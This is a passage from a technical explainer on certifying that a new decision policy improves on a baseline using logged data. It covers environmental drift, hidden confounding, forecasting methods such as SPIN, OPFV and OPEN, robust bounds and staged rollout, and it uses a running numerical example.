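Even where the answer is yes, the team has to allow for sampling error. Namkoong and colleagues and Kausik and colleagues prove that their methods converge to the correct bound in large samples, but this does not by itself give a 95% guarantee for a particular log. Kausik and colleagues also describe a version that puts a Hoeffding confidence interval around each transition probability before searching for the worst case.

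In the example with five independent decisions, 2,000 records of B would give a 95% margin of about 0.03 around B's success rate. If the baseline's value is known exactly, this margin lowers the tipping value from 1.25 to about 1.14. In a service with many recorded states, each interval would use fewer records, and all the intervals would have to hold at once, so the tipping value would be even lower.

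## Certifying improvement for a future date when the environment drifts

Every bound so far describes the service as it was when it produced the log. If success rates are changing, the log's average can be a poor estimate of performance in the months after deployment, even when there is no hidden confounder and every action has support.

Suppose the 10,000 decisions in the running example were spread evenly over ten months, with B chosen at random for 200 of the 1,000 decisions each month. B's success rate was 69% in the first month and fell by two percentage points a month, to 51% in the tenth. A's stayed at 50%. The totals match the original log, with 1,200 successes in 2,000 B decisions and 4,000 in 8,000 A decisions, so the pooled estimate is still a gain of 0.08 with a lower bound of 0.064, and the team would issue the certificate.

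If the trend continues, B will succeed in 47% of cases in month 12:

> always B = 0.47
>
> baseline = 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.494
>
> gain = −0.024

A straight line through B's ten monthly rates forecasts the 0.47 correctly on average, but with less precision. Each monthly rate has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.035. The forecast's standard error is

> 0.035 × √( 1/10 + (12 − 5.5)² / 82.5 ) ≈ 0.027

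where 5.5 is the average month and 82.5 is the sum of the months' squared distances from it. The pooled rate has a standard error of only 0.011. With a similar forecast for A, the 95% lower bound on the gain in month 12 is about −0.064, so the team would keep the baseline.

The standard error of B's forecast rises to 0.038 for month 15 and 0.071 for month 24. A certificate based on a forecast therefore has to specify the date or period it covers.

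### How each kind of drift appears in a log

The pooled totals hide drift, so the team has to break the log down by date, action and context.

| Kind of drift | What appears in the log | Why the team might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend | An action's success rate rises or falls steadily | The trend is small compared with monthly noise |
| Cycle | The rate repeats by weekday or season | The log is shorter than one full cycle |
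| Jump | The rate changes suddenly on one date | The jump happens after the log ends |
| Change in who arrives | The mix of contexts changes, but success rates within each context do not | The context that matters is not recorded |
| Change caused by the policy | The rate falls faster after heavier use of an action | The behavior policy always used the action equally often |

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, distinguish covariate shift, a change in who arrives, from concept drift, a change in how outcomes depend on the context and action. A company that enters a new country may face both, because the new customers have a different mix of ages and incomes, and people of the same age and income may want different products.

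Covariate shift is easier to handle. Suppose B succeeds with 70% of new customers and 40% of returning ones, A succeeds with 50% of each group, and two thirds of the logged customers were new. B's overall rate is then 60%, as before. If the share of new customers falls below one third, "always B" becomes worse than the baseline. A candidate that gives B to new customers and A to returning ones beats the baseline in both groups, so no change in the mix can make it worse than the baseline. When a candidate is better in some contexts and worse in others, the team needs a forecast of the mix or a range for it. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) fits the outcome model by robust regression to handle such shifts and proves bounds on the resulting bias.

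Time can also act as a confounder. Suppose A and B both succeed 70% of the time in the first half of the log and 30% in the second, and the service cut its use of B from 30% of decisions in the first half to 10% in the second. B's pooled success rate is 60% and A's is 47.5%, although the actions are equally good. Since the log records the date, the team can remove this error by using each period's own propensities.

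### Testing for a change

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for logs of sequential decisions. It works as follows:

1. Pick a possible date for the change, some distance from both ends of the log.
2. Estimate the value of each action in each state, assuming the best decisions afterwards, once from the data before that date and once from the data after it.
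3. Measure the difference between the two sets of estimates, giving less weight to dates near the ends.
4. Repeat for every possible date and keep the largest difference.
5. Simulate how large that difference would be by chance if nothing had changed, and compute a p-value.

The test can detect gradual as well as sudden changes. To find the most recent change, the analyst applies it to longer and longer windows ending today and stops at the first rejection. A learning algorithm then uses only the data since that point. In a 2018 study that sent medical interns phone messages to encourage physical activity, this procedure led to about 100 extra steps per person per day in some specialties.

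This test is designed to ignore changes in which states occur, because these do not alter the best action in a given state. They can still alter a policy's value, as the example with new and returning customers showed, so the test is not quite suited to certifying improvement.

Discarding old records is the right response to a jump, but it can fail with a trend. In the running example, B succeeded in 65% of cases in the first five months and 55% in the last five, a difference of more than four standard errors. If the team keeps only the last five months, the estimated gain is 0.04 with a lower bound of 0.017, so the team would still certify "always B", and the certificate would still be false in month 12. Testing for a trend again within those five months would miss the decline more than half the time.

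*Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) detects jumps by comparing neighbouring windows of the log. Its analysis assumes that every jump changes the behavior policy's value by more than a threshold. But that value can be a poor signal of changes that affect a candidate policy that acts differently. In the running example, B's success rate fell by 18 points over the log, but the service's overall rate fell by only 3.6 because staff used B for a fifth of cases. If A's rate had risen by half a point a month, the overall rate would not have changed.

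### Forecasting both policies

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extended the stationary safety test to a future date. Their method, SPIN, divides the log into episodes, which are separate sequences of decisions such as one day of a patient's treatment. It searches for a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest:

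1. For each past episode, use importance weighting to estimate what the candidate would have earned in it. Do the same for the baseline.
2. Regress each policy's estimates on functions of time, and extend the fitted curve to the target date.
3. Create an artificial history by reversing the sign of each episode's regression error with probability one half and adding the errors back to the curve. Fit the regression again and make a new forecast.
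4. Repeat step 3 many times to find how far forecasts vary relative to their standard errors.
5. Compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, each with error rate α/2. Deploy the candidate only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.

Statisticians call step 3 the wild bootstrap. The team has only one history of the service, so it cannot directly observe how much a forecast would vary between histories. Reversing signs keeps each error's date and size, whereas ordinary resampling would shuffle errors between dates, which is a problem when some episodes are much noisier than others. Even ten monthly estimates allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 artificial histories.

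The error rates in step 5 add up to α, so the test allows for a mistake in either forecast. But as with hidden confounding, separate bounds are more cautious than a bound on the difference. In the running example, using normal percentiles instead of the bootstrap, a forecast gain for month 12 would have to exceed

> 1.96 × (0.027 + 0.012) ≈ 0.077

to pass, where 0.012 is the standard error of the baseline's forecast. A single bound on the difference would require only 0.040. SPIN's plain importance weights are noisier than B's success rate, and would raise the requirement to about 0.10. In a service with no drift, a true gain of 0.08 would therefore usually fail. This is the price of allowing for a trend that might not exist.

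Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interest in each product followed a seasonal cycle. The baseline was close to the best policy for the starting conditions. They compared SPIN with a similar method that assumed a stationary environment, and averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each method. A failure meant deploying a policy worse than the baseline, and the target failure rate was 5%.

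| Speed of drift | Failures: stationary test | Failures: SPIN | Improvement: stationary test | Improvement: SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

A version that forecast future values but skipped the safety test failed in 38–40% of cases when there was drift, so even a good forecast needs an allowance for its error. SPIN's failure rate was somewhat above the target at the two higher speeds of drift. The bootstrap has the promised coverage only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and Chandak and colleagues also reused test data in later rounds to reduce the number of records needed.

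Slow drift was the most dangerous for the stationary test. Faster drift made rewards fluctuate more, which widened the test's confidence intervals, so the test kept the baseline more often. Slow drift left the intervals narrow enough for the test to approve candidates whose advantage was disappearing.

A slow trend is also harder to detect. Suppose B's success rate in the running example averaged 53% and fell by only half a percentage point a month. The pooled test would certify "always B" in about 78% of logs, while a test for a trend in B's rate would raise an alarm in about a quarter. By month 12, "always B" would be slightly worse than the baseline. The loss would be only 0.002, but the table counts failures regardless of size.

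In a diabetes simulator where a patient's sensitivity to insulin changed over time, SPIN again stayed near its 5% target and the stationary test did not. The simulator's trends did not exactly fit SPIN's assumptions. All this evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers knew the propensities and chose the form of drift.

### What the forecast assumes

SPIN needs the recorded propensities, and every action's propensity must stay above some positive minimum throughout the log. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating propensities from the data could increase the failure rate. The errors around the trend must also be independent across episodes. A month-long advertising campaign that raised every result would violate this and make the forecast look more precise than it is.

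The method also assumes that the environment does not change abruptly, as when a robot breaks a part or receives new sensors, and that the drift would have been the same whatever actions the service took.

The functions of time used in step 2 matter most. Chandak and colleagues prove coverage for a Fourier basis, a set of sine and cosine waves. These repeat, so if the longest wave lasts ten months, the forecast for month 12 equals the fitted value for month 2. In the running example that is between 0.65 and 0.69, depending on the number of waves, while a straight line predicts 0.47. With the Fourier forecast, the team would probably certify "always B". With enough waves, the curve passes through all ten monthly rates, so the team could not detect the problem from its fit to the log. Chandak and colleagues recommend goodness-of-fit tests, but these can only compare curves over the period already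 observed. The team needs a reason from outside the log to expect a repeating pattern or a continuing decline.

### Limiting the speed of change

Instead of choosing a curve, the team could assume a limit on how much the environment changes between episodes, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Let ε_R be the largest change in any action's average reward, and ε_P the largest total change in the probabilities of the next state. With discount factor γ and rewards of at most Rmax in absolute value, Chandak and colleagues prove that a policy's value changes per episode by at most

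> γ × Rmax × ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and ε_P = 0.001, the first term is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 per episode. After ten episodes it reaches 99, and the largest possible total reward is 100, so the bound allows almost any value.

Shifts of this size can happen. Suppose customers stay in a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total value of 100. Then the environment changes so that, at each step, they have a 0.0005 chance of moving permanently to a state that gives a reward of −1. The next-state probabilities change by a total of 0.001, and the value drops to about 90.6. This small change has a large effect because customers face it at every step.

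For single decisions, γ is zero and only the change in average rewards remains, so the bound is more useful. In the running example, the average B record is 6.5 months older than month 12. If A stays constant and B's success rate falls by at most ℓ a month, B's rate in month 12 is at least 0.60 − 6.5ℓ. The gain of 0.08 stays positive if ℓ is below about 1.5 points a month, or 1.2 after allowing for sampling error. The team can compare this tipping value for drift with past changes. The actual decline of two points a month exceeds it.

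### Using patterns that recur

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, object to regressing past estimates on time because, when the environment changes often, each period has few records and the date alone is a weak predictor of what comes next. Their estimator, OPFV, instead uses past records that share a recurring feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season.

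Suppose B succeeds 70% of the time on weekdays and 35% at weekends, while A always succeeds half the time. B's pooled rate is 5/7 × 0.70 + 2/7 × 0.35 = 0.60, so the pooled gain is still 0.08, which is correct for a future period of whole weeks. For a holiday weekend, though, the gain from "always B" is 0.8 × (0.35 − 0.50) = −0.12. To evaluate such a weekend, OPFV gives weekday records a weight of zero and multiplies the ordinary importance weights of weekend records by 7/2.

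Matching records by weekday does not remove other changes over time, so the estimator adds a model f(x, t, a) that predicts the outcome from the context, date and action. For each logged record i, it computes

> match weight × importance weight × ( outcome − f(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ) ) + average of f(xᵢ, target date, a) over the candidate's actions

and then averages over all the records. If part of the outcome depends only on the recurring feature, the matched records estimate that part without bias. The remaining bias is the error in the model's prediction of how outcomes differ between the matching past dates and the target date.

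Finer features, such as the combination of season and weekday, leave less for the model to predict, but fewer logged records match them. Shimizu and colleagues choose among features by estimating the bias and variance that each would produce, using the finest feature as the reference for bias. The log must contain at least one period that matches the target, and the usual support condition must hold.

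In simulations by Shimizu and colleagues, the log covered one year with eight seasons, and the target dates fell in the following year. OPFV had a smaller mean squared error than stationary methods or trend regression when the seasons explained much of the variation in rewards, but all the methods performed about the same when the seasons explained little. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to use the older methods under drift, but their simulations were built around repeating seasons.

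A steady decline is harder for OPFV. In the running example, matching by weekday would use records from all ten months and rely on the model to capture the decline. Shimizu and colleagues used a random forest, which predicts by averaging past outcomes and so cannot continue a trend beyond the end of the log. For month 12, it would at best predict 51% for B, the last rate in the log. "Always B" would then appear to gain 0.008, when it is actually worse by 0.024.

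They also trained policies on a month of records from a Chinese video app and evaluated them on the following month. The outcome was a user's watch time on a video divided by the video's length.

| Method | Average value over ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV, feature chosen from the data | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Predicting outcomes with no time feature | 1.48 | 0.31 |
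| Trend regression | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust, stationary | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Importance weighting, stationary | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The lead over the simple outcome model is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.22 if the runs were independent, so the lead could easily be chance. The values were also estimates from the second month's log, since nobody ran the policies on the app.

Shimizu and colleagues judge accuracy by mean squared error, so the team would have to add a confidence bound to certify improvement. An interval based on the spread of the weighted records would account for sampling error but not bias from the model. The log should also contain several cycles, because a good December in a single year of data could be due to the season or to one unusual event.

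### When the policy causes the drift

So far, B's success rate would have fallen whatever the service did. Suppose instead that customers tire of B, so its success rate falls each month by 0.10 times the share of decisions that used B. Staff used B for 20% of decisions, which produces exactly the logged decline of two points a month. If the service switches to "always B" at the start of month 11, the rate falls by ten points over that month:

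> B's success rate in month 12 = 0.49 − 0.10 = 0.39
>
> gain = 0.39 − 0.494 = −0.104

A forecast that treats the decline as external predicts a loss of 0.024, less than a quarter of the true one.

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, use the term active nonstationarity for drift caused by past actions. In their example, a robot receives a reward of 8 for finishing its daily task by walking and 10 by running, but running wears out the motors and reduces the next day's reward for both. Running is better on any single day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing it and make the damage worse. The messages to medical interns may have a similar effect, since people who receive many prompts can stop responding.

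Their method, OPEN, assumes that the rule governing change is itself fixed. Given a policy's current value and the policy the service runs now, the distribution of the first policy's next value must always be the same. The procedure is:

1. Use importance weighting to estimate the candidate's value in each past episode.
2. Weight each pair of consecutive episodes again by how likely the candidate was to take the earlier episode's actions. This estimates how its value would have changed if it had been running.
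3. Regress the candidate's value in the next episode on its value in the current one.
4. Apply the fitted rule repeatedly to forecast the episodes after deployment.

Step 3 needs a correction because we have a noisy estimate of the current value, not the value itself. If the noise varies as much as the values themselves, ordinary regression halves the slope, and a policy that keeps 90% of its value each episode would appear to keep only 45%. OPEN uses the estimate from the previous episode as an instrument. That earlier estimate is related to the current value but uncorrelated with the noise in the current estimate, so it can remove the bias.

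Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine wears out, diabetes treatment and the dispatch of air ambulances. In the robot example, the data came from a policy that made the robot mostly walk, and OPEN correctly predicted that a policy that made it run more often would decline faster once deployed. OPEN's bias was generally lower than that of trend regression or stationary weighting, but when the drift was fast, its variance was sometimes high enough to cause large errors.

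OPEN's fitted rule provably converges to the true rule if the true rule is linear, but OPEN does not provide a confidence bound. It can therefore be used to warn about a harmful policy, but not to certify an improvement by itself.

It also has a strict support requirement. If an episode is a month of 1,000 decisions, the log must include months in which staff chose B every time. In the running example, staff chose B for 20% of cases every month, so the log is equally consistent with a decline caused by B and one with an outside cause. Varying B's share between months would help distinguish the two explanations, but predicting the effect of a 100% share would still require extrapolation.

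### Worst cases over a set of possible futures

If the team has no reason to expect a particular pattern, it can ask how badly the candidate would do in any future that is not too different from the past. Blanchet and colleagues measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and consider every future distribution P whose divergence from the logged distribution P₀ is at most a radius δ. The candidate's worst-case value is then

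> max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ × ln E( exp(−Y/λ) ) − λ × δ ]

where Y is the outcome under the candidate and the expectation is over P₀. This formula replaces a search over all possible distributions with a search for one number, λ. The analyst estimates the expectation by importance weighting. The worst future multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(−Y/λ), so low outcomes become more common.

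In the running example, the outcome is success or failure, so the worst case is simply the lowest success rate q within the radius:

> q × ln(q / 0.60) + (1 − q) × ln( (1 − q) / 0.40 ) ≤ δ

| Radius δ | Lowest value of "always B" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 |
| 0.013 | 0.52 |
| 0.034 | 0.47 |

If the floor is a fixed 0.52, the tipping radius is 0.013 before sampling error. But the baseline's value may also change in the future. "Always B" loses its advantage if B falls to 55% and A rises to 55%, which can happen within a radius of about 0.0056 if B tends to fail in the cases where A would succeed. We cannot rule this out from the log, because no case shows the outcome of both actions. Learning a policy with the highest worst-case value, as Blanchet and colleagues do, therefore does not guarantee an improvement over the baseline.

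They suggest two ways to choose the radius. One is to measure how much existing environments differ. They measured differences between cities for a program that encouraged people to vote in Michigan's August 2006 primary. The other is to treat robustness as insurance and choose the largest radius for which the team will accept the loss in expected value. A certificate needs the first kind of reasoning, because the loss a team will accept has no bearing on how much the environment will change.

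When there is a trend, past differences can also understate future ones. In the running example, the divergence between any month's success rate for B and the pooled rate is at most about 0.017. At that radius, the lowest value of "always B" is about 0.51, so the team would correctly reject it for falling below a floor of 0.52. The bound would still be wrong, because the true value in month 12 is 0.47. Covering that month requires a radius twice the largest divergence in the log.

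Blanchet and colleagues assume no hidden confounding, known propensities above a fixed minimum and bounded outcomes. They show that, under some further conditions, the error in the estimated worst case shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is approximately normal. This allows a large-sample confidence bound on the worst case, but only for the chosen radius.

Such a divergence limit also excludes any future containing something that has zero probability in the log. If a new type of customer will make up even 1% of cases, the divergence is infinite and no radius is large enough. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A shift to customers slightly older than any in the log then counts as a small change. As with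 the smoothness limits for missing support, the team has to decide which customers are similar.

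## Deciding to deploy when several threats are present

A team that has checked "always B" against each threat separately still has only one estimated gain, and that gain must cover all the allowances together. In the original log of the running example the gain is 0.08. Suppose the team assumes that hidden confounding stays within Γ = 1.1 and wants 95% confidence:

> 0.080 (estimated gain) − 0.032 (confounding) − 0.017 (sampling error) = 0.031

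If B's success rate later falls by d while A's stays the same, the success rate of "always B" falls by d and that of the baseline, which uses B for a fifth of cases, falls by 0.2d. The gain therefore shrinks by 0.8d, so a fall of just under four points in B's success rate would eliminate the remaining 0.031. In the log with a steady decline, B's success rate fell that much in two months.

| Assumed Γ | Gain left after confounding and sampling error | Later fall in B's success rate that it covers |
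|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 8.0 points |
| 1.05 | 0.047 | 5.9 points |
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 3.8 points |
| 1.15 | 0.014 | 1.7 points |

A table like this is more useful than a single verdict because people who disagree about Γ can each see how much drift they would have to rule out.

### When allowances add up

We can add these three allowances because each covers a separate source of error. If each allowance covers the worst error from its source, regardless of the other two, their sum covers any combination of the three errors. The sum is cautious because all three errors would rarely be at their worst together.

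The drift allowance depends on where the fall occurs. If B gets worse only in cases that staff would have given A, the baseline is unaffected, so the gain shrinks by the full fall in the average, and 0.031 covers a fall of only 3.1 points.

Addition fails when one allowance takes its starting point from another. In the log where a rule barred B from a quarter of contexts, a slope limit of L = 1 lowered the gain of "always B" from 0.085 to 0.054, an allowance of 0.031. Confounding at Γ = 1.1 in the other contexts takes 0.024, so adding the two would leave 0.030. But the slope limit extrapolates from B's success rate where the log has B records, and at Γ = 1.1 the true rate there could be 0.568 instead of 0.60:

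> 0.75 × 0.568 + 0.25 × (0.568 − 0.125) − 0.515 = 0.022

The confounding lowers both terms, and simple addition leaves out the second effect. The safe order is to compute the confounded range first and then extrapolate from its lower end.

### Dividing the error rate

Only quantities estimated from data use up part of the allowed error rate α, so assumed limits such as Γ, L or a maximum speed of drift use none of it. If a certificate relies on two confidence bounds, each can have an error rate of α/2, as in SPIN's forecasts of the candidate and the baseline.

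Reporting the bound at many values of Γ does not require dividing α among them, provided the candidate policy stays the same. Because the true confounding corresponds to a single value of Γ, the tipping value is misleading only if the bound at that true value is wrong, which happens with probability at most α.

A team that tests several candidates does need to divide α among them. If it fixes k candidates in advance, it can test each at α/k. The bound on "always B" then falls only a little, from 0.064 to 0.057 with five candidates and to about 0.052 with twenty.

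Unplanned tests on the same log are more dangerous. If a team learns only that its first candidate failed, and then tests a second that it would have tested next anyway, the total error rate is still at most 2α. That limit no longer holds once the team looks at why the first candidate failed and uses what it finds to choose the second. Suppose B is very slightly worse than A in each of 20 groups of 500 records. After a failed test, the team assigns B to the groups where B happened to do better in the test records and A to the rest, then tests this new policy on the same records. The new policy will show an average gain of about 0.022 and pass a 5% test more than nine times in ten, although it is no better than the baseline. The team can avoid this by keeping some records unopened for a later attempt or by waiting for new ones.

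### Threats that change each other

When a hidden confounder grows stronger, an action can appear to improve even if its effect hasn't changed. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, the choice between A and B makes no difference. Suppose staff ignore difficulty in the first month, so both actions succeed 52% of the time. They gradually learn to give B to easy cases, and by the tenth month B succeeds in 60% of its cases and A in 50%. A straight line through the monthly rates predicts 62% for B and just under 50% for A in month 12, a gain of about 0.10, although the true gain is zero throughout.

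The one warning sign in the log is that A's success rate falls as B's rises, while the overall rate stays at 52%. Re-sorting the same cases produces this pattern, but a real improvement in B and a real decline in A could too. An estimate of Γ from one period does not apply to another, because Γ rises from 1 to 2 over these ten months.

*Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows some hidden factors that change over time. Each factor must either stay fixed throughout a sequence of decisions or affect all sequences equally at a given time. The assumption covers a customer who is always difficult, or a month when every case is harder. It doesn't cover a customer whose own problem slowly worsens. If the assumption holds, the method's predictions converge to the right answer, which is a weaker guarantee than a confidence bound.

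Γ also has no effect where a fixed rule made the decisions, because it multiplies the odds of an action, and odds of zero stay zero. A sensitivity analysis of the contexts where the rule barred B would therefore show no sensitivity, although the log contains nothing about B there. A fitted model can hide this gap by giving B a propensity of, say, 2% in those contexts. Γ = 1.1 then changes the figure to between 1.8% and 2.2%, and the conclusion looks robust. The uncertainty there comes from extrapolation, so the team needs a limit on outcomes or slopes.

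When the baseline is the behavior policy, the tipping value stays at 1.25 however rarely staff chose B, although the sampling error grows as B becomes rarer. The tipping value doesn't change because the guaranteed gain before sampling error is the share of A decisions multiplied by a term that depends only on the two success rates and Γ.

| Share of B in 10,000 decisions | B records | Tipping value before sampling error | After sampling error |
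|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 5% | 500 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 2% | 200 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1.25 | None: the bound is below zero even at Γ = 1 |

Discarding old records to deal with drift has a similar drawback. If the team kept only the last two months of a ten-month log in which nothing had changed, the tipping value after sampling error would fall from 1.19 to about 1.13.

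### Methods for two threats at once

Support can be missing for a reason that the log does not show. For example, staff may never offer B to someone who threatens to complain. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (Cui and Li, 2025) relaxes the marginal sensitivity model to allow for this. The limit Γ applies to all but a share δ of the cases that received each action. For the exempt cases, confounding may be arbitrarily strong, and the true propensity may be zero or one.

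When outcomes are success or failure, we can apply the same assumption to "always B". In the worst case, B fails in every exempt case that received A, which lowers the guaranteed gain at Γ = 1.1 from 0.048 to 0.048 − 0.8δ. The guaranteed gain reaches zero at δ = 6%. A team could defend Γ = 1.1 for most customers and still doubt that fewer than 6% are exempt.

Cui and Li do not bound the average effect, because they allow unbounded outcomes and the exempt cases could then give it any value. They study the overlap-weighted effect, which gives most weight to cases where both actions were likely and none to cases where one action was certain. A positive result shows that B helps the customers for whom staff might have chosen either action. It therefore supports a narrower candidate policy than "always B", which also changes the decision for everyone else.

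Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine several datasets when no single one is both unconfounded and representative of the place where the policy will run. Suppose region 1 has an instrument, which shows that B succeeds with 70% of customers who have a good payment record and 40% of the others, but its mix of customers is unusual. Region 2 has no usable instrument, but its mix matches the target, with good records for a third of customers. Combining them gives

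> 1/3 × 0.70 + 2/3 × 0.40 = 0.50

The method finds the relationships that fit all the datasets within sampling error, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those relationships, which guards against sparse data. Liao and colleagues prove that, for simple linear models, the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best one shrinks with high probability in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records.

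That guarantee concerns the learned policy's distance from the best policy, so the learned policy can still be worse than the baseline. The analyst must also know which causal mechanisms differ between the regions and have instruments or proxies that carry enough information about every relevant variable. The method applies to a future date only if some dataset already reflects that date's conditions.

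### The decisions available

| Decision | When it makes sense | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The bound stays above zero after every allowance that people who know the service consider plausible | Software chose B at random, and nobody expects B to decline |
| Deploy only where the evidence is strong | The bound is above zero in some contexts but not overall | Use B where the log has B records, and A where a rule barred it |
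| Collect more data | The sign of the bound depends on an assumption that new data could test | Staff used their own judgment, so Γ could be well above 1.19 |
| Keep the baseline | The possible gain is too small to repay the cost or risk of finding out | A gain of 0.01 that depends on Γ = 1 |

For the third case, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the guarantees such methods can provide, similarly recommends that practitioners not trust the evaluation when the range of possible values is wide, unless they have additional data that resolve the confounding.

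New data could also mean a new field. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, consider logs that record everything staff used when some of those fields will be unavailable after deployment, perhaps for legal reasons. Deleting the fields before the analysis would create hidden confounding. They keep them in the denominator of the weight instead:

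> weight = candidate's probability given the available fields / behavior policy's probability given all logged fields

Kim and colleagues also test whether a missing field is worth collecting. They use one half of the log to learn a policy with the field and a policy without it, and the other half to compare the two. Suppose the field records whether a case is easy or hard, and 55% of cases are easy. B succeeds in 70% of easy cases and A in 60%, while in hard cases B succeeds in 30% and A in 40%. Without the field, the best policy is "always B", with a value of 0.52. A policy that uses the field would reach 0.565, so the field is worth collecting if it costs less than the equivalent of 0.045 of a success per decision. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting it whenever the estimated net benefit is positive. A certificate would need the lower confidence limit on that benefit to be positive,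 and the comparison assumes that the log is complete and that every action has a minimum propensity.

Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, ask whether any policy improves on giving everyone the same action. They prove that answering this question never requires more data than finding such a policy and, under certain conditions on the search algorithm, requires less. With many small groups, the differences between groups can together be too large to be due to chance even if no single group's difference is clear. A positive answer gives the team a reason to pay for a trial but not a policy to deploy.

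### Deploying only where the evidence is strong

Limiting a candidate to the contexts where it does best can protect against confounding as well as sampling error. Suppose B succeeds 70% of the time in half of the contexts and 50% in the other half, while A succeeds 50% everywhere. "Always B" and a policy that uses B in the first half and leaves the second to staff both have an estimated gain of 0.08. Before accounting for sampling error, the tipping value is 1.29 for "always B" and 1.67 for the limited policy, because the limited policy makes no changes in the second half, where B has no estimated advantage to offset any harm from confounding.

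Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, developed a search that finds such contexts for two actions:

1. Split the training data in half, and use the first half to find the policy with the highest estimated value.
2. Keep every other policy whose estimate is too close to that one to tell them apart.
3. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the highest-scoring one.
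4. On the second half, choose the version with the highest value, scoring each abstention as the average outcome of the two actions plus a small bonus p.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy that never abstains by at most a constant times

> ( d × ln(n/d) + ln(1/α) ) / ( p × n × κ² )

where n is the number of records, d measures how flexible the set of policies is, and κ is the smallest propensity of either action. This shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from the logarithm, while the usual guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The faster rate counts the bonus as part of the policy's value. Without the bonus, the rate is the usual one.

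For n = 10,000, κ = 0.2, d = 10, α = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the expression is about 1.8, but no shortfall can exceed 1. So the certificate has to come from a separate test, as with the theorems for SPIBB and pessimism. Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the baseline's action, repeat the search with k different bonus sizes, and test each result on held-out records at level α/k.

Simulations compared the abstaining method with Thomas and colleagues' 2015 procedure and with simply testing the policy that had the highest estimated value. In more than 2,000 runs, the abstaining method kept the rate of false improvements at or below the 5% target. Testing the top policy worked better with 500 records or fewer, but from 1,000 records the abstaining method found improvements more often and found larger ones. The data were synthetic and met the theorem's requirements of known propensities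 and no confounding.

The bonus can also be read as protection against drift. Suppose future outcomes could differ from logged ones by up to a distance s, measured by how far probability has to move. Sawarni and colleagues show that maximizing the worst-case value is then the same as maximizing value with a bonus of s/2, if abstaining means choosing between the actions with equal probability. The policy commits to an action only where that action's advantage exceeds s. In the running example, B leads A by 0.10, so the policy would commit to B only if s were below 0.10. The equivalence does not hold when the baseline decides the cases where the policy abstains, unless the baseline also chooses between the actions with equal probability.

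If staff decide the cases where the policy abstains, they can use information that the log lacks. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) includes this option in the policy search by adding a router that sends each case to a person or the algorithm, and it can account for the cost of the person's time. Staff's logged results on the cases routed to them indicate how they will do after deployment, as long as they keep working in the same way. A team that hands routine cases to the algorithm should check this, because staff may then have more time for each remaining case or may lose practice.

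### Releasing in stages

Randomizing a small share of decisions addresses both missing support and hidden confounding. Within that share, software randomly assigns each case to the candidate policy or the baseline, and staff cannot move cases between the groups. Both groups then contain the same mix of easy and hard cases, apart from sampling error. The candidate can also take actions that the old rules never allowed.

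The comparison group must follow the baseline, including any private judgment that staff use. A trial of B against A would not test whether B improves on that baseline. Suppose only B would work in 30% of cases, only A in 20%, both in 30% and neither in 20%. The trial would show B ahead by 60% to 50%. But suppose staff can recognize two thirds of the cases where only B works, and choose B in those and A in all others. They already succeed in 70% of cases, so always choosing B would lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

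In the running example, the candidate's expected success rate is 0.60 and the baseline's is 0.52. To detect this gain with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level, each group needs

> (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.08² ≈ 475 decisions

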